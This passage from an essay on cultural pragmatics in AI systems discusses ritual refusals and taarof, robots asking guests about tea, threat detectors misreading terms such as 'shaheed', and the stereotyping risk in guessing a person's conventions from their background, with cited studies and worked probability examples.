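Nine native Chinese speakers and three native Japanese speakers ranked three replies to each of ten messages in their own language: one from PragAlign, one from an unaided model, and one from a model told to consider the relationship, the channel and the tone. The Chinese raters put PragAlign's reply first 51% of the time and gave it a significantly better average rank than either alternative. The Japanese raters put it first 40% of the time but ranked the unaided model's replies slightly higher on average, and the differences weren't significant. Three raters are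 too few to tell whether Japanese speakers have different preferences.

The study measures the benefit of a question but not the effort of answering it, since the raters saw only the finished replies. Zhong and Hachisuka limit the assistant to one question because asking about every missing detail would burden the user. The assistant also questions its own user, who has no reason to be ritually polite to it. A guest might repeat a ritual refusal if asked, so a robot would do better to ask the host about local manners, or to ask the guest in advance how she would like it to treat a first "no".

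A system that misreads people also tends not to ask them what they want, because it calculates little benefit from asking. Suppose again that leaving a guest without tea she wants is a loss of 4, pouring unwanted tea is a loss of 1, and asking a question that gets a frank answer is a loss of 0.2. After the guest has refused one offer on each of three visits, a robot that takes refusals literally calculates an expected loss of less than 0.01 from leaving her without tea, so it doesn't ask. With the true figures, its best choice without asking would be to pour, at an expected loss of 0.52, so asking would be much better.

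The designer can avoid this by giving the robot more than one behaviour model and having it ask when the models lead to different actions. With these losses, the robot should pour whenever the chance that the guest wants tea is above 20%. After one refusal, that chance is 10% under the literal model and 49% under the ritual model, so the robot should ask. This works only if the designer knows enough to include the second model.

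A system that flags threats usually can't ask people what they meant, because a dangerous person would lie. It can instead take no automatic action and pass the case to someone who knows the custom. If one misread phrase causes most of a group's false alarms, informed reviewers could clear many of them quickly. But a real threat may go unanswered while it waits for review. And if nearly all the delayed posts come from one community, its members still get worse service than everyone else.

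### Whether correcting for culture is stereotyping

Most of these remedies require the system to know which conventions a person follows. If it guesses from a name, a face or an accent, it treats the person as a typical member of a group, which most people would call stereotyping. The guess will often be wrong. Even heritage speakers of Persian often departed from taarof in the TaarofBench study, so a system that discounted every refusal by someone with an Iranian surname would override many people who meant no. Gohari Sadr and colleagues recommend letting users control how a system adapts to them instead of having it guess from their background.

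Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system that learns from a group can also learn the group's prejudices. Even material that researchers produce to teach norms can contain stereotypes. In *Cultural Adaptation within Repeated Social Interactions*, Liu, Reichart and Korhonen (2026) had a language model write scenes from five countries and asked people from those countries to check 100 of them. The reviewers judged 90% free of stereotyping, and most of the scenes they flagged portrayed Japanese women.

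One reply to the objection is that a robot that ignores culture is still guessing. If it takes every refusal literally, it assumes that every guest comes from a place where people mean their refusals literally. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that language models tend to treat societies as more similar than they are. This is a good argument against using one default for everyone, but it doesn't justify treating a surname as proof of what a guest means.

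A better reply is to treat the convention as uncertain and use each person's behaviour to estimate whether they follow it, without guessing where they come from. Suppose the robot has no information about a guest's background and assigns a 50% chance that she follows ritual refusal. After one refusal, it should put the chance that she wants tea at 36%. If she refuses a second offer and accepts a third, the chance that she follows the convention rises to 92%, and the chance that she wants tea to 75%. If she refuses all three, the chance that she wants tea falls to 6%.

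Liu and colleagues tested a more ambitious version of this idea. Small language models tried to get something from a character who would cooperate only if they followed unstated local norms. After each conversation, a judge scored the model's manners from −1 to 1, and the model wrote down its guesses about the norms for next time. With these notes, the best model's average score rose from 0.13 to 0.34, and it improved by 0.12 in scenes it hadn't practised. The researchers then invented norms, such as paying respect to children in all situations, and gave the character no nationality. In these scenes, of which there were only 15, the same model's score rose from −0.42 to −0.03. It still broke the norms about as often as it followed them, but it had learned something it couldn't have inferred from a cultural label.

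Real people seldom give explicit scores, and the politest may give the least feedback. If a guest accepts an Iranian host's first offer of tea too eagerly, the host will probably smile and pour it without revealing the mistake. A system that learns from visible reactions may therefore be slowest to correct its misreadings in the communities where correction is most needed.

Learning from the individual also takes several encounters, while a threat detector may have to judge a single post. It can still use facts about the language without guessing who the author is. For example, it can take into account that Arabic speakers customarily call the dead "shaheed" in every Arabic post, whatever the author's ethnicity or religion. This changes only the likelihood. Raising the prior probability of a threat because the author seems to be Arab is much harder to defend, since it makes every ambiguous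 act by an Arab look more hostile, including acts that would be classified as harmless if anyone else did them.
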